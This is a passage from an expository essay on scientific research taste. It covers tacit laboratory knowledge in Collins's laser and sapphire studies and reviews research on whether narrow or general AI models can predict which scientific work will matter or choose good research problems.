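The Nobel laureates' most cited papers had surprising keywords but a less surprising mix of journals than average, so the laureates seem to have combined ideas in new ways within a familiar literature. Shi and Evans suggest that prize committees may simply prefer work that their own discipline recognizes. They also cite earlier research in which creative scientists, including Nobel laureates, drew on groups that had little contact with one another. Even where a laureate has wide interests, as eminent scientists are often said to, those interests may reflect curiosity or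 freedom that came with success, and may have had little to do with the prizewinning choice.

### What the papers leave out

Citation studies capture only what scientists write down. According to Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Harry Collins, then a sociology student at the University of Essex, looked around its laboratories for a thesis topic in 1970 and found a group trying to copy a new laser.

Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, describes how other laboratories tried to copy the TEA laser, which a Canadian defense laboratory announced in 1970. The laser uses carbon dioxide at atmospheric pressure, where an electric current tends to collapse into a single spark instead of spreading evenly through the gas. The Canadian laboratory solved this by sending very short pulses across the laser rather than along it. The device was not expensive, and anyone who had built a simple version could build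 another in a few days. Yet Collins found that no laboratory got one working from written instructions alone. The laboratories that succeeded had contact with people who had already done it.

Polanyi's account of tacit knowledge would lead one to expect this, but it leaves open whether the missing knowledge was broad or just unwritten. A later case that Collins followed more closely helps to answer that. Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, describes a measurement that a Moscow group had reported for about 20 years and nobody in the West could repeat. Physicists wanted to know how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire, because they needed mirrors for gravitational-wave detectors. The quality factor, Q, measures this. If a crystal vibrates f times a second, the size of the vibration falls to about 37% of its starting value in a time

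τ = Q/(πf)

Moscow's best quality factor of 4 × 10⁸ implies a decay time of about 53 minutes for a crystal that vibrates 40,000 times a second. Western groups had not exceeded 5 × 10⁷, which implies less than 7 minutes.

In 1998 physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, but they still didn't measure a high Q. He came back in the summer of 1999, and after another week they measured a Q above 10⁸. The Glasgow group had learned to hang the crystal from a very short thread and to save the best vacuum for the final runs, which halved the pumping time. Above all, it had learned patience from its visitor, who would go on making tiny changes for days when the group would once have accepted a value after a morning of similar readings.

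None of this is broad knowledge, and most of it is easy to put into words once someone notices it. Collins lists ordinary reasons why such things go unwritten. Journals are short of space, experts don't realize what a newcomer needs to hear or sometimes that a habit matters at all, and some things are easier to show than to describe. Collins suggests that slightly fuller experimental reports would help.

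Systems that learn from publications therefore have difficulty acquiring the unwritten part of experimental taste, and covering more fields helps little. A frontier language model trained on every paper in every field would still lack the information about how long the thread should be. A narrow system trained on good records from one laboratory might do better.

But Collins also describes a kind of tacit knowledge that people cannot explain at all, such as how they form acceptable sentences in their native language. He thought that none of this knowledge passed between Moscow and Glasgow, because both groups already shared a broad "language of science". The scientists could learn the craft in a few weeks because they had already learned so much else.

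The Glasgow group also had to decide whether the Moscow result was worth more of their time. In the months after the first visits, they tried twenty ways of hanging a crystal that their visitor had left behind. Then he checked his notebooks and told them that the crystal was not as good as he had said. The group went on believing him, because its leader had watched him work and thought he was superb. An outsider might have taken the correction for an excuse. The group's judgment about the result's significance rested partly on physics and partly on the ordinary human ability to tell whether someone is careful and honest.

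Collins later put more weight on this kind of shared knowledge. According to Taber's (2013) review of Collins's 2010 book, Collins came to think that an important form of tacit knowledge resides in society as a whole and that individuals draw on it. He counts some laboratory craft as an example. That seems to conflict with the sapphire case, where people could describe most of the tricks afterward. The two accounts are consistent if the tricks are narrow but the ability to learn them from another person is general.

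### A narrow subject on a general foundation

A specialist's taste can cover a narrow subject and still depend on much general understanding. Collins gives the example of a pupil learning to solve equations, who must already know that an *x* in chalk means the same as an *x* in print, and that its meaning doesn't change with the day of the week. A teacher can say which week she taught the class to solve equations, but not which week the pupils learned to use symbols. Dunbar's biologists likewise had to follow a conversation, notice a colleague's doubt and understand why people care about a disease.

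People can use "narrow" in two senses without noticing. A molecular biologist is narrow compared with other scientists, but far more general than a system that predicts protein structures.

However large they are, studies of scientists cannot show whether a system without that general understanding could do the same work. Suppose that a scientist's success depends on two things:

success = a + b × (knowledge of other fields) + c × (ordinary general understanding)

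Scientists differ a lot in how much they know about other fields, so a study can at least try to estimate b. But every scientist has the general understanding of an educated adult, so even a study of seventeen million papers cannot estimate how much success would fall without it.

Some scientists have excellent taste, though no living scientist is an expert in most fields. This rules out a strong version of the generality view, in which taste requires expertise in most fields. Taste may still require roughly what an educated adult knows, plus deep knowledge of one field and perhaps some knowledge of its neighbors. A language model trained first on general text and then on chemistry would meet that requirement, but a system trained only on chemical data would not.

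General understanding may still be only how people acquire taste. Children learn Go from teachers who talk to them, but AlphaGo learned to play better than any of them without understanding language. Perhaps a machine could similarly learn which experiments are informative. It is easier to imagine a machine learning to judge the length of a thread than the importance of a disease, which depends on facts about human lives that no table of chemical measurements contains.

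Researchers can give AI models the same training in one field but different amounts of general training, then compare which problems the models pick. This is close to an experiment nobody can run on people, which is to raise a scientist without language or everyday knowledge and see which problems she picks.

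## How much breadth a model needs to predict which research will matter

Systems that predict which research will work or attract attention provide the closest thing to that comparison. They range from the narrowest, which have learned only which words occur together in one field's abstracts, to the broadest, which began as language models trained on text about almost everything. They all rank options that somebody else supplies, so their results are evidence about a model's judgment, but only slight evidence about whether it can propose good directions of its own.

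### Words from a single field

Thermoelectric materials turn a difference in temperature into electricity, and researchers are always looking for better ones. Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, looked for them in text. They collected about 3.3 million abstracts from journals likely to cover materials research, and trained a small neural network to predict which words appear near one another. The network turns each word into a vector, which here is a list of 200 numbers, and words that keep similar company get similar vectors. The similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them:

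similarity(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| and |b| are the lengths of the vectors. With two numbers per word instead of 200, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0.

The researchers gave the network no explicit knowledge of chemistry, yet some materials ended up close to the word "thermoelectric" without ever sharing an abstract with it. One of them, a compound of cesium, silver, gallium and selenium, had strong links to terms such as "chalcogenide" and "band gap", which also appear in work on known thermoelectrics.

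To test such picks, Tshitoyan and colleagues retrained the network on 18 sets of abstracts, each ending in a different year, and checked which materials later appeared in the literature as thermoelectrics. The top 50 were on average eight times as likely to appear within five years as a random unstudied material. They were three times as likely to appear as materials with a band gap, an electronic property most good thermoelectrics need. The second comparison is fairer because a specialist would start with materials that have a band gap.

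The network's top five picks from abstracts published before 2009 included one material that, after a 2012 paper, became one of the best thermoelectrics known. Researchers suggested two others as good thermoelectrics eight or nine years after the network would first have picked them. Nobody had studied the last two by 2019, and both contain expensive or toxic elements.

Calculations of the power factor, which partly determines how good a thermoelectric is, suggest that the network found good materials and didn't just predict which ones would become fashionable to study. Its top ten untested picks averaged 40.8 microwatts per centimeter per kelvin squared, compared with 11.5 for all untested candidates and 17.0 for known thermoelectrics.

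This is good evidence that a very narrow system can have some experimental taste. But people supplied the word "thermoelectric", so the system did not have to decide that thermoelectrics were worth looking for. It also could not weigh cost or safety. One of its top five materials contained mercury, which would have made anyone with a little general knowledge hesitate.

Anubhav Jain, a co-author, told Berkeley Lab that the method could point to materials people should study but haven't. *14 examples of how LLMs can transform materials science and chemistry* describes a later variation, in which a team looked for hydrogen-carrying molecules with a language model trained on scientific articles. Such a model gives a word a different vector in each sentence, which can capture context that the 2019 network's vectors left out. Radaković, Batalović and Novaković (2026), in *Word embeddings as autonomous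 predictors in materials design*, went back to fixed vectors and cautioned that these vectors depend on the training text.

### Watching papers spread

DELPHI, a program by James Weis and Joseph Jacobson of the MIT Media Lab, uses even less knowledge of the subject. It works from records about papers, such as their authors, institutions and citations, and tracks how the network of connections among them grows. MIT News' *Using machine learning to predict high-impact research* explains that DELPHI is designed to identify papers that will be in the top 5% for impact five years after publication. Impact is roughly how central a paper is in the network compared with others of its age.

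In a blinded historical test, DELPHI identified 19 of 20 seminal biotechnologies from 1980 to 2014. According to MIT News, it finds more than twice as many high-impact papers as citation counts alone, in some cases within a year of publication. Weis and Jacobson proposed it as a tool for funders and listed 50 recent papers they expected to have high impact by 2023.

Scientists exercise taste when they decide to build on a new paper, and DELPHI's predictions depend on adding up those decisions. It could help a funder back promising work early, but it can't be used to judge a project before anyone has reacted to it. A researcher choosing a problem has to make that judgment.

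### A map of concepts

Mario Krenn and his colleagues try to make forecasts before the paper exists. They build a network of scientific concepts and link two concepts whenever a paper's title or abstract mentions both. The version in *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (Gu and Krenn, 2024) has 123,128 concepts, taken from about 2.4 million papers. The links between them come from a larger set of more than 58 million papers. The oldest link, between "naked eye" and "apparent diameter", comes from Robert Hooke's 1666 paper about Jupiter and Saturn.

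A neural network trained on this map takes two concepts that no paper has yet combined and predicts whether the combination will attract at least 10 citations within three years. The map covers every field, but the network's inputs describe only how concepts connect and how often people cite them, not what they mean.

Gu and Krenn then built SciMuse, which gives pairs of concepts to the language model GPT-4 and asks it to suggest research projects. At Germany's Max Planck Society, 110 research group leaders rated 4,451 of these projects for interest on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 2.40, and about a quarter got a 4 or a 5.

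Gu and Krenn used these ratings to compare a tiny neural network with GPT-4o, a general system. The network had a single layer of 50 artificial neurons and learned from about 2,250 ratings. Its input was 25 numbers describing each pair of concepts, not the idea itself. GPT-4o was given the ideas and some of the evaluators' paper titles, but no ratings to learn from. Each system's score was how often it would rank a randomly chosen interesting idea above a randomly chosen dull one, so guessing would score 50%.

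| System | Ranks the interesting idea higher | Share of its top five rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Small network | 63.2% | 49.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.4% | 41.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.4% | 45.8% |

GPT-4o ranked the whole list better, but the small network was slightly better at the top, which matters most to someone who will read only a few suggestions. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of breadth, because the small network had ratings to learn from while GPT-4o had the text. Neither did very well, perhaps partly because only one person rated each idea and people tended to prefer ideas close to their own work. GPT-4o did improve on GPT-3.5, which suggests that better general models are better at predicting these ratings.

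### A model that had read only neuroscience

The work closest to a real test of breadth is on predicting results. This is part of taste because a researcher has to guess what an experiment will show before deciding whether to run it. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) describes BrainBench, a test made of 200 abstracts from a neuroscience journal, each paired with a version in which neuroscientists changed the result, for example by turning an increase into a decrease. The test-taker has to pick the real abstract. The 171 human experts were right 63.4% of the time. Fifteen general language models averaged 81.4%, and every one beat the experts.

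In *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge*, Luo, Sun and Love (2024) asked whether this takes broad training. They used GPT-2, an old, small design with 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. They trained one copy from scratch only on neuroscience publications from 2002 to 2022. They also took a copy that had already been trained on general web pages and trained it further on the same neuroscience text.

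The models answered by perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp[−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₜ)/t]

Each p is the probability the model gave to the next piece of text, and t is the number of pieces. A three-word result with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4. If changing the last word lowers the final probability to 1/64, the perplexity rises to 8, so the model picks the original.

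The model trained only on neuroscience scored 63% on 200 questions, and the one given general training first scored 63.5%, a difference of one question. Both matched the experts, though the narrow model fell short until Luo and colleagues changed how it split text into pieces before reading it. They based the pieces on neuroscience vocabulary, which kept more technical terms whole.

This is the best single result for the narrow-learning view in this line of work, though a test with 200 questions could easily miss a real difference of several points. The large general models were still about 18 points ahead. Their training was far more varied, but they were also at least 50 times as large and trained on much more text, so the gap could come from size or the amount of text instead of breadth. Size helps even without breadth, since a 774-million-parameter GPT-2, also trained only on neuroscience,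 beat the experts. TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, did comparatively badly despite its general training.

A follow-up, *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), makes the result harder to interpret. It describes GPT-2 models trained on the same literature with every character in reverse order. They did at least as well as the models trained on normal text, and the larger ones beat the experts. No person could learn neuroscience from reversed text, so one reading is that predicting results needs no human-like understanding, which would support the case for narrow systems. Another is that published abstracts contain statistical patterns that reveal the answer but would not help a scientist predict the outcome of an experiment nobody has run.

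BrainBench also tests only whether a model can identify the true result, so a model could do well on it without being able to tell which of the 200 studies mattered.

### A judge trained on citations

Tong and colleagues trained models on citations, a proxy for importance. From 2.1 million papers on the preprint server arXiv, they paired papers from the same subfield that appeared at about the same time. They kept a pair only if the two papers differed by at least 8 citations and the lower count was at least 30% below the higher, so a pair with 100 and 80 citations would be excluded. This left 720,341 pairs, about 83% of them from physics.

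The next step was fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The model sees the two titles, abstracts and dates, writes out some reasoning, and names the paper it expects to have more citations. It does this eight times for each pair. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The training method then compares each answer with the others in its group:

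advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of the eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the kind of reasoning that led to the right answers more likely. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that pair.

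For the main test, Tong and colleagues used 1,000 new pairs with bigger differences in citations. They showed each pair twice, once in each order, and counted it as correct only if the model was right both times. Random answers would score 25%, and a model that always chose the first paper would score zero. A model that chose the same paper both times for a reason unrelated to citations, such as its title coming first in the alphabet, would score about 50%, which is the more demanding baseline.

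The largest judge from the Qwen3 family, with 30 billion parameters, scored 69.7% before this training and 82.7% after it. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general model that OpenAI has since surpassed, scored 81.6% without any special training. The gap of 11 pairs in 1,000 is too small to show which is better. GPT-5.4 did better in computer science (87.5% against 83.5%), and the judge did better in mathematics and physics.

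A second model then learned to propose ideas that the first kind of model would rank highly. It reads a highly cited paper and writes several follow-up ideas, and a smaller judge with 4 billion parameters compares every idea with every other. Each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins, so if there are eight ideas, one that wins five of its seven comparisons gets 5/7.

A panel of three general language models preferred the trained model's ideas to the untrained version's 81.5% of the time. The figure was 73% when the judge used during training was a 4-billion-parameter model with no citation training, so most of the improvement over an even split did not depend on anything learned from citations. The panel was also asked which idea would get more citations, so it used much the same standard as the judge. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, so we don't know whether they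 would have worked.

### Trained on one field, tested on all

The best evidence on breadth comes from a version of the experiment in which Tong and colleagues trained the models on only the 75,530 pairs from computer science, then tested them on every field.

| Starting model (parameters) | Before | Computer science pairs only | Pairs from all fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | 5.3% | 55.2% | 61.9% |
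| Qwen2.5 (3 billion) | 28.0% | 68.2% | 72.8% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 50.2% | 72.2% | 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5 (14 billion) | 58.2% | 79.6% | 79.9% |
| Qwen2.5 (32 billion) | 63.5% | 81.8% | 81.5% |
| Qwen3 (4 billion) | 58.1% | 68.9% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3 (30 billion) | 69.7% | 76.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 46.3% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Every model improved in every field, including those it had no examples from. For the smallest model, much of the improvement probably came from learning to stop favoring one answer position, since it started far below chance. That explanation fits the large models less well. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 did as well after training on computer science alone as after training on all the fields.

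Qwen3 scored much lower after the narrower training, especially in physics, where the 30-billion-parameter model scored 70.9% instead of 81.2%. The narrower range of fields may explain the drop, but some of it could also come from having fewer examples, since the computer science set was only about a tenth as large as the full one. Training on 75,530 pairs drawn from all fields, the same number as in the computer science set, would separate the two explanations.

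Transfer to biology was weaker. On 160 pairs of biology preprints, even the 30-billion-parameter judge trained on all the arXiv fields gained only 5.6 points, or nine pairs.

These results suggest that good papers in different fields have enough in common for examples from one field to improve a model's judgment in others, as the narrow-learning view requires. But they don't show that a narrow system can have taste, because all of these models began as general language models.

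The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 79.1% on physics pairs after fine-tuning on computer science alone, and 79.4% after fine-tuning that included almost 600,000 physics pairs. Computer science papers cannot have taught it which physics results are exciting, so it must already have known much of what it needed. The fine-tuning presumably taught it to use that knowledge. If so, the model needed to learn only a little about taste, and this transferred easily to physics because it could draw on broad knowledge it already had.

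Accuracy also rose with size among the Qwen2.5 models trained on all fields, from 61.9% for the smallest to 81.5% for the largest. The experiment doesn't show whether this is because larger models can hold more general knowledge, which would support the generality view, or because they can learn more from the same pairs.

### What citations reward

Citations are a weak proxy for importance. Papers by famous authors or on fashionable topics get more citations than other papers of the same quality. Suppose 1,000 people work on one topic and 50 on another. A routine paper cited by one in twenty researchers on the first topic gets 50 citations, while a superb paper cited by half the researchers on the second gets 25. A model trained on citations to judge papers learns to prefer the routine one.

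Pairing papers from the same subfield only partly prevents this, because some subfields are as broad as "machine learning". In one pair, the judge had to choose between a new algorithm for training language models and a method for generating training data, published a week apart. It correctly chose the algorithm, giving as one reason that algorithms stay useful for longer. That reason is sensible, but the algorithm also came from the team behind the Qwen models, whose work many people follow, and this may have contributed as much to its citations.

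Tong and colleagues ran two checks. The first used 541 pairs of papers that shared a computer science professor as an author and came from the same subfield and the same three months. The second used 245 pairs with very similar topics. Training still improved the two Qwen3 judges by 8 to 12 points, which makes it unlikely that they merely learned to recognize eminent authors, rich universities or popular subjects. The checks can't rule out the influence of smaller differences in fashion within a topic or of a famous co-author.

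The 30-billion-parameter judge was also 88.5% accurate at predicting which of two conference submissions reviewers had scored higher, up from 76.8% before training. Reviewers usually score a paper before it has many citations, so this suggests that the judge learned something about quality as specialists see it. The test was easy, though, because Tong and colleagues drew the pairs from the best-rated and worst-rated tenths of each year's papers, with a typical gap of about 6 points on a 10-point scale.

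None of this helps identify work that is recognized late. Tong and colleagues tested the judge on papers from 2025, using citations counted in July 2026, about 7 to 19 months after publication. The judge scored 83.1%, and it did about as well on papers too recent for the original model to have seen, so it can predict what researchers will cite soon. But work that takes longer to catch on, like the first reports of CRISPR, would count as unimportant in both training and testing. Tong and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest modeling how citations grow over time.

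SciMuse gives some direct evidence that citations can be a poor guide to what interests scientists. Ideas built from concepts with a high citation forecast got an average rating of 2.35, while ideas from random pairs of concepts got 2.45. Gu and Krenn call the evidence for that difference weak, and the difference could be due to chance. But they also found that the more citations a concept already had, the higher the forecast for its combinations and the lower the ratings from group leaders. Interest ratings don't measure importance either, since an idea can be worth pursuing even if a scientist finds it too obvious to be interesting.

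### One researcher's taste

A few groups have tried to avoid relying on citations by having a model learn one person's taste, much as Rangarajan suggested doing with a master scientist.

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, split the job in two. First, a language model scores each research proposal on six criteria, including novelty, importance and generality. These scores are the same for everyone. Then the system learns how much each researcher cares about each criterion:

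preference for A over B = w₁(A₁ − B₁) + … + w₆(A₆ − B₆) + adjustments

A₁ and B₁ are the two proposals' scores on the first criterion, w₁ is the weight this researcher gives it, and the adjustments are rules for special cases. Suppose proposal A scores one point higher than B on novelty but one point lower on generality. A researcher with weights of 0.6 for novelty and 0.2 for generality prefers A by 0.4. A colleague with those weights swapped prefers B by the same amount, though both score the proposals the same way.

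Seven researchers in quantum algorithms each made 25 comparisons, 15 for the system to learn from and 10 to test it. The system scored 0.693 on a measure that gives more weight to choices the researcher felt sure about, where 1 would mean predicting every choice correctly in both orders. The language model scored 0.479 when it was given the 15 comparisons and asked to predict the rest.

Most of that success came from the shared weights and rules that Fan and colleagues started with, which were learned from the verdicts of AI judges that could see how past projects had turned out. Those alone scored 0.680. Adding personal data improved the result by roughly one pair out of about 70 test pairs. The personal part may matter more where people disagree, and two of the seven did make opposite choices between the same proposals. When Fan and colleagues replaced the shared weights and rules with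 Tong and colleagues' judge, the score was 0.644, and with a judge not designed for science it was 0.583.

*TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used far more data per person. Two doctoral researchers each rated 2,000 ideas written in response to 400 requests that users had submitted to the website Chenhao Tan helped to build. Tan, who argues that people should keep choosing science's problems, is one of the paper's authors. A separate model learned to predict each researcher's ratings, then judged a small language model's ideas as that model learned to write them.

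The two researchers had similar taste. A model trained on the first researcher's ratings predicted which of two ideas that researcher would rate higher 76.6% of the time, and a model trained on the second researcher's ratings did so 74.7% of the time. Models trained on the ratings of three AI systems were right only 54% to 67% of the time, and the pattern was similar when predicting the second researcher's ratings. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the models trained on AI ratings also received a summary of the literature. Still, a general model's taste was apparently a poor substitute for either researcher's.

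The ideas themselves were less impressive. Each researcher compared 30 of them with ideas from GPT-4.1, by then an old model, without knowing which was which. One preferred the personalized idea 19 times and the other 17 times. Choosing at random would favor the personalized idea 19 or more times out of 30 about 10% of the time. As in the study by Tong and colleagues, nobody carried out the ideas.

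Both systems depend on general language models, GPT-5.5 in one case and recent Qwen models in the other. This fits the split in Fan and colleagues' formula between the weights that distinguish one researcher from another and the assessment of how novel or important a proposal is. A narrow system could easily store the weights, which take up very little space. The assessment takes knowledge, which a general model supplied in both projects.

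### The missing experiment

All the models that learned research taste from citations or personal ratings of full proposals had narrow training only in the last stage. The same fine-tuning still needs to be tried on models whose initial training was also narrow.

A group could train three models of the same size on equal amounts of text: one on physics alone, one on all the sciences, and one on general text with some physics in it. The group would then train all three on the same pairs of physics papers and give them the same test on later ones. If the physics-only model did as well as the others, the narrow-learning view would have much stronger support than it has now. If it did worse, mainly on papers that turned out to matter outside physics, the result would match what Fodor's argument predicts.

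A model trained only on physics papers would have trouble with Tong and colleagues' exact method, because it may not be able to follow instructions or write out its reasons. The group could have all three models give a simple score instead. The amount of training text is a bigger difficulty. The neuroscience text that Luo and colleagues used was less than a thousandth of what a large general model is trained on, and a fair comparison would have to limit the general model to the same amount of text. The comparison would then show what breadth adds for small models, which may differ from what it adds for large ones.

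Even a model trained only on neuroscience papers picks up some of what an educated adult knows, because the papers mention patients, families, mice and money. Researchers can at least vary how broad the training text is. Luo and colleagues planned to start by adding text from a neighboring field, such as psychology, to see whether it changes how well a small model predicts neuroscience results.

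## Whether general models choose good problems

In most of those tests, people or programs supplied the options and the model only ranked them. A researcher often starts with only a literature and a rough subject. General models know about more subjects than any scientist does, so if breadth were enough for taste, they should choose good problems from that starting point. The models tested so far mostly chose worse problems than people did, though few were among the best available in late 2026.

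### Proposals compared with a year of papers

*IdeaTaste*, a benchmark from November 2026, is the largest test. It covered four areas of AI research and gave language models only papers published by the end of 2025, about 30,000 to 95,000 per area. A model had 20 steps to plan, search these papers and write each proposal. *IdeaTaste* then compared the six models' proposals, more than 90,000 in total, with the papers that people published in the same area from January to August 2026.

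One score measures whether models read what people read. If a proposal cites 20 papers, a human paper cites 30, and 10 of them are the same, the two share 10 of 40 distinct papers, an overlap of 0.25. The designers found the closest human paper for every proposal and the closest proposal for every human paper, then combined the average overlaps:

matching = 2PQ/(P + Q)

P is the average for the proposals and Q is the average for the human papers. A model that repeatedly proposes work in one small area of the literature might have a P of 0.20 but a Q of only 0.05, which gives a score of 0.08.

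For the other score, which compares ideas, a language model summarized every document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model then checked, under each heading, whether any similar proposal agreed with each human paper. The designers also compared the 2026 papers with one another to set a human baseline. On average, the tested models reached about 26% of this baseline on citations and 18% on ideas. No model reached half of it on either score in any area.

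The human level is low because researchers in one area mostly do different things. On ideas it ranged from 10.5% to 13.9%, so scoring 18% of that level means the models anticipated only about 2% of what people went on to propose. Each human paper also had thousands of other papers it might match, but usually only 300 model proposals. To check whether this explained the gap, the designers had two of the models write as many proposals as there were papers. The scores rose slowly and leveled off far below the human level.

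*IdeaTaste* concludes that the models' main weakness is deciding how to pursue a problem, not finding one. It gives a breakdown by heading for two of the six models. The table shows the share of 2026 papers that had a match under each heading, averaged over the four areas, for runs in which each agent had an assigned topic.

| Heading | Other 2026 papers | Llama 4 Scout | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
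| Problem | 24.3% | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Motivation | 35.9% | 13.7% | 3.1% |
| Approach | 5.0% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Research plan | 5.0% | 1.3% | 0.1% |

People matched one another about five times as often on problems as on approaches, since an approach is more specific, and both models also matched people far more often on problems. Under every heading, Llama 4 Scout matched people roughly a third as often as they matched one another, so it had no special weakness in approaches. DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell further behind on research plans, but even on problems it had only about a tenth as many matches as people did. These figures don't show that the models already choose problems well.

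The overall idea score doesn't settle this either, because it gives rare matches more weight. The weight of a heading is −log₂ p, where p is the share of human papers that match another human paper under that heading. In machine learning systems, p is 0.283 for problems and 0.040 for approaches, so the weights are 1.8 and 4.6. Approach and research plan together carry nearly three quarters of the total weight, so a model could choose the same problems as people and still score poorly.

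A smaller comparison is more informative about problem selection. The designers labeled each document in automated research by its task, meaning what it works on. The human papers covered 200 tasks, while the same number of proposals from DeepSeek-V4-Flash covered only 36 when the model chose its own direction. Giving the model a list of the most common tasks and methods, with their shares of recent papers, raised this only to 39. It rose to 125 when the designers assigned each agent a topic, and to 192 when the agents could also see earlier proposals. The model could work on a wide range of problems, but it needed outside direction to do so.

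### Unusual or just weak?

Scoring proposals by how well they match a community's work rewards conformity. In the mid-1990s, a proposal to find out what Mojica's repeats were for would have matched almost nobody's work. Even a sensible alternative can count as a miss. Some language models consist of many specialized parts called experts, and a computer wastes time whenever it has to fetch an expert that isn't in fast memory. In one 2026 paper, researchers retrained the component that selects experts so that it would favor those used recently. An AI proposal addressed the same problem by predicting which experts would be needed next, without changing the model. This counted as a different approach, though it wasn't obviously worse.

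In *IdeaTaste*, eleven experienced reviewers assessed 96 proposals and 96 human papers without knowing which were which. Each document received two reviews, on scales from 0 to 100.

| | 2026 papers | All AI proposals | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 54.0 | 45.3 | 63.5 |
| Soundness | 49.8 | 38.5 | 51.0 |
| Feasibility | 75.4 | 63.8 | 67.2 |
| Expected success | 70.7 | 50.4 | 61.7 |
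| Overall rating | 49.5 | 38.5 | 46.9 |

The proposals did worse than the papers on average, so the models' choices were worse than people's as well as different. Proposals with no human counterpart scored lower for expected success than those with one (46.6 against 54.2), which suggests that most of these unmatched proposals were not brilliant ideas the field had overlooked. But the two groups scored almost the same for contribution (45.1 and 45.5). The reviewers seem to have considered the unusual ideas less likely to work but about as valuable if they did.

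The comparison favors people in one respect, because the ideas in published papers have usually survived an attempt to carry them out, while the proposals have not, and reviewers did not see the ideas that human researchers had tried and dropped. The blinding was also imperfect. Reviewers judged 86% of the proposals to be AI work, though they also judged 39% of the human papers to be AI work.

The choice of models matters even more. Several of the six were small or cheap, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, and none was among the strongest general models of late 2026. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored higher than the human papers on contribution, though only 16 of its proposals went to reviewers. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but had the lowest overall rating, 22.5. Matching human ideas is therefore a poor guide to quality, and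 the reviews are better evidence that these particular models had worse taste than published researchers.

### Choosing the next step

*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) tested how well models make a much smaller decision, the choice of a project's next step. The questions came from 19 machine learning papers released from December 2025 to February 2026, after the models' stated training cutoffs. For each question, a model saw a project's goal and results along with two possible next steps, one recommended in the project's own paper and the other taken from a similar paper. One team, for example, had trained an AI system to answer questions by searching biomedical papers. The team wanted to give the system more tools, such as one for following citations, and the alternative was to let experts approve or redirect its decisions.

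There were 80 such pairs. As in Tong and colleagues' test, models saw each pair in both orders and counted as agreeing with the authors only if they chose the authors' option both times, so random answers would score 25%. Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Pro, scored between 45.0% and 67.5%. They chose the other option both times in 15.0% to 36.2% of pairs, and in the rest their answer changed with the order.

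A crude rule, choosing the option whose wording was closer to the project description, would have agreed with the authors in 80% of pairs, more often than any model did. The rule would have worked because the alternative had been written for a different project. But disagreeing with the authors is not necessarily a mistake. They may have recommended what they had the equipment or funding to do, and nobody tried both steps to see which was better.

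People did not agree with the authors very often either. Ten participants answered questions about 23 of the pairs, seeing each pair in only one order, and chose the authors' option in 61% of 95 answers. On this easier test, a model whose choice changes with the order would agree with the authors half the time. If we count those cases as half, the lowest-scoring model would agree with the authors between 54% and 59% of the time, and the highest-scoring one between 74% and 76%. The best model may therefore have agreed with the authors more often than the participants did, though the sets of pairs differed and the human sample was tiny.

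The models also shared some preferences. On average, each consistently rejected the authors' choice in about 26% of pairs. If their rejections had been independent, two models would both have rejected it in about 7% of pairs, but they did so in 15.6%. The models often chose to test an idea at larger scale or in more settings where the authors had wanted a new method or application. Some of the agreement may come from pairs in which the alternative was better, so any good judge would have picked it. Some probably comes from similar training.

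Most of these preferences stayed the same when the question was reworded. In one rewording, Trehan and Chopra asked the models to predict what the original researchers would choose, instead of what the project should do. GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 switched to the researchers' option more often with this wording than with the others. In at least some cases, the two models could apparently tell what the researchers wanted but recommended something else.

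### Telling good ideas from very good ones

Another group tested three models from 2025 on a harder version of the citation task. It started from papers on reinforcement learning for language models from early 2024, kept 38 that improved the training method itself, and fitted a straight line to each paper's citations over its first 15 months:

citations after t months = a + bt

The slope b is the paper's citation velocity. The models compared short descriptions of the papers' core ideas in pairs, and the group turned their choices into a ranking with a method like the one used for chess ratings. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all failed to predict the real order. Longer summaries of the methods, available for 25 of the papers, did not help much. When Gemini saw each paper's full introduction and methods, its ranking had a correlation of 0.525 with the real one, where 1 would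 be perfect. But those sections often discuss the results, which reveals part of the answer.

GPT-5.4 did much better on Tong and colleagues' pairs, perhaps because it is a newer model, but those pairs also had large gaps in citations. The 38 reinforcement learning papers all came from one specialty and had at least 20 citations, so there was less to distinguish them. General models may be able to separate promising work from unpromising work without being able to rank the promising work. That would be very useful to a funder sorting applications, but a scientist with several good options needs to rank them.

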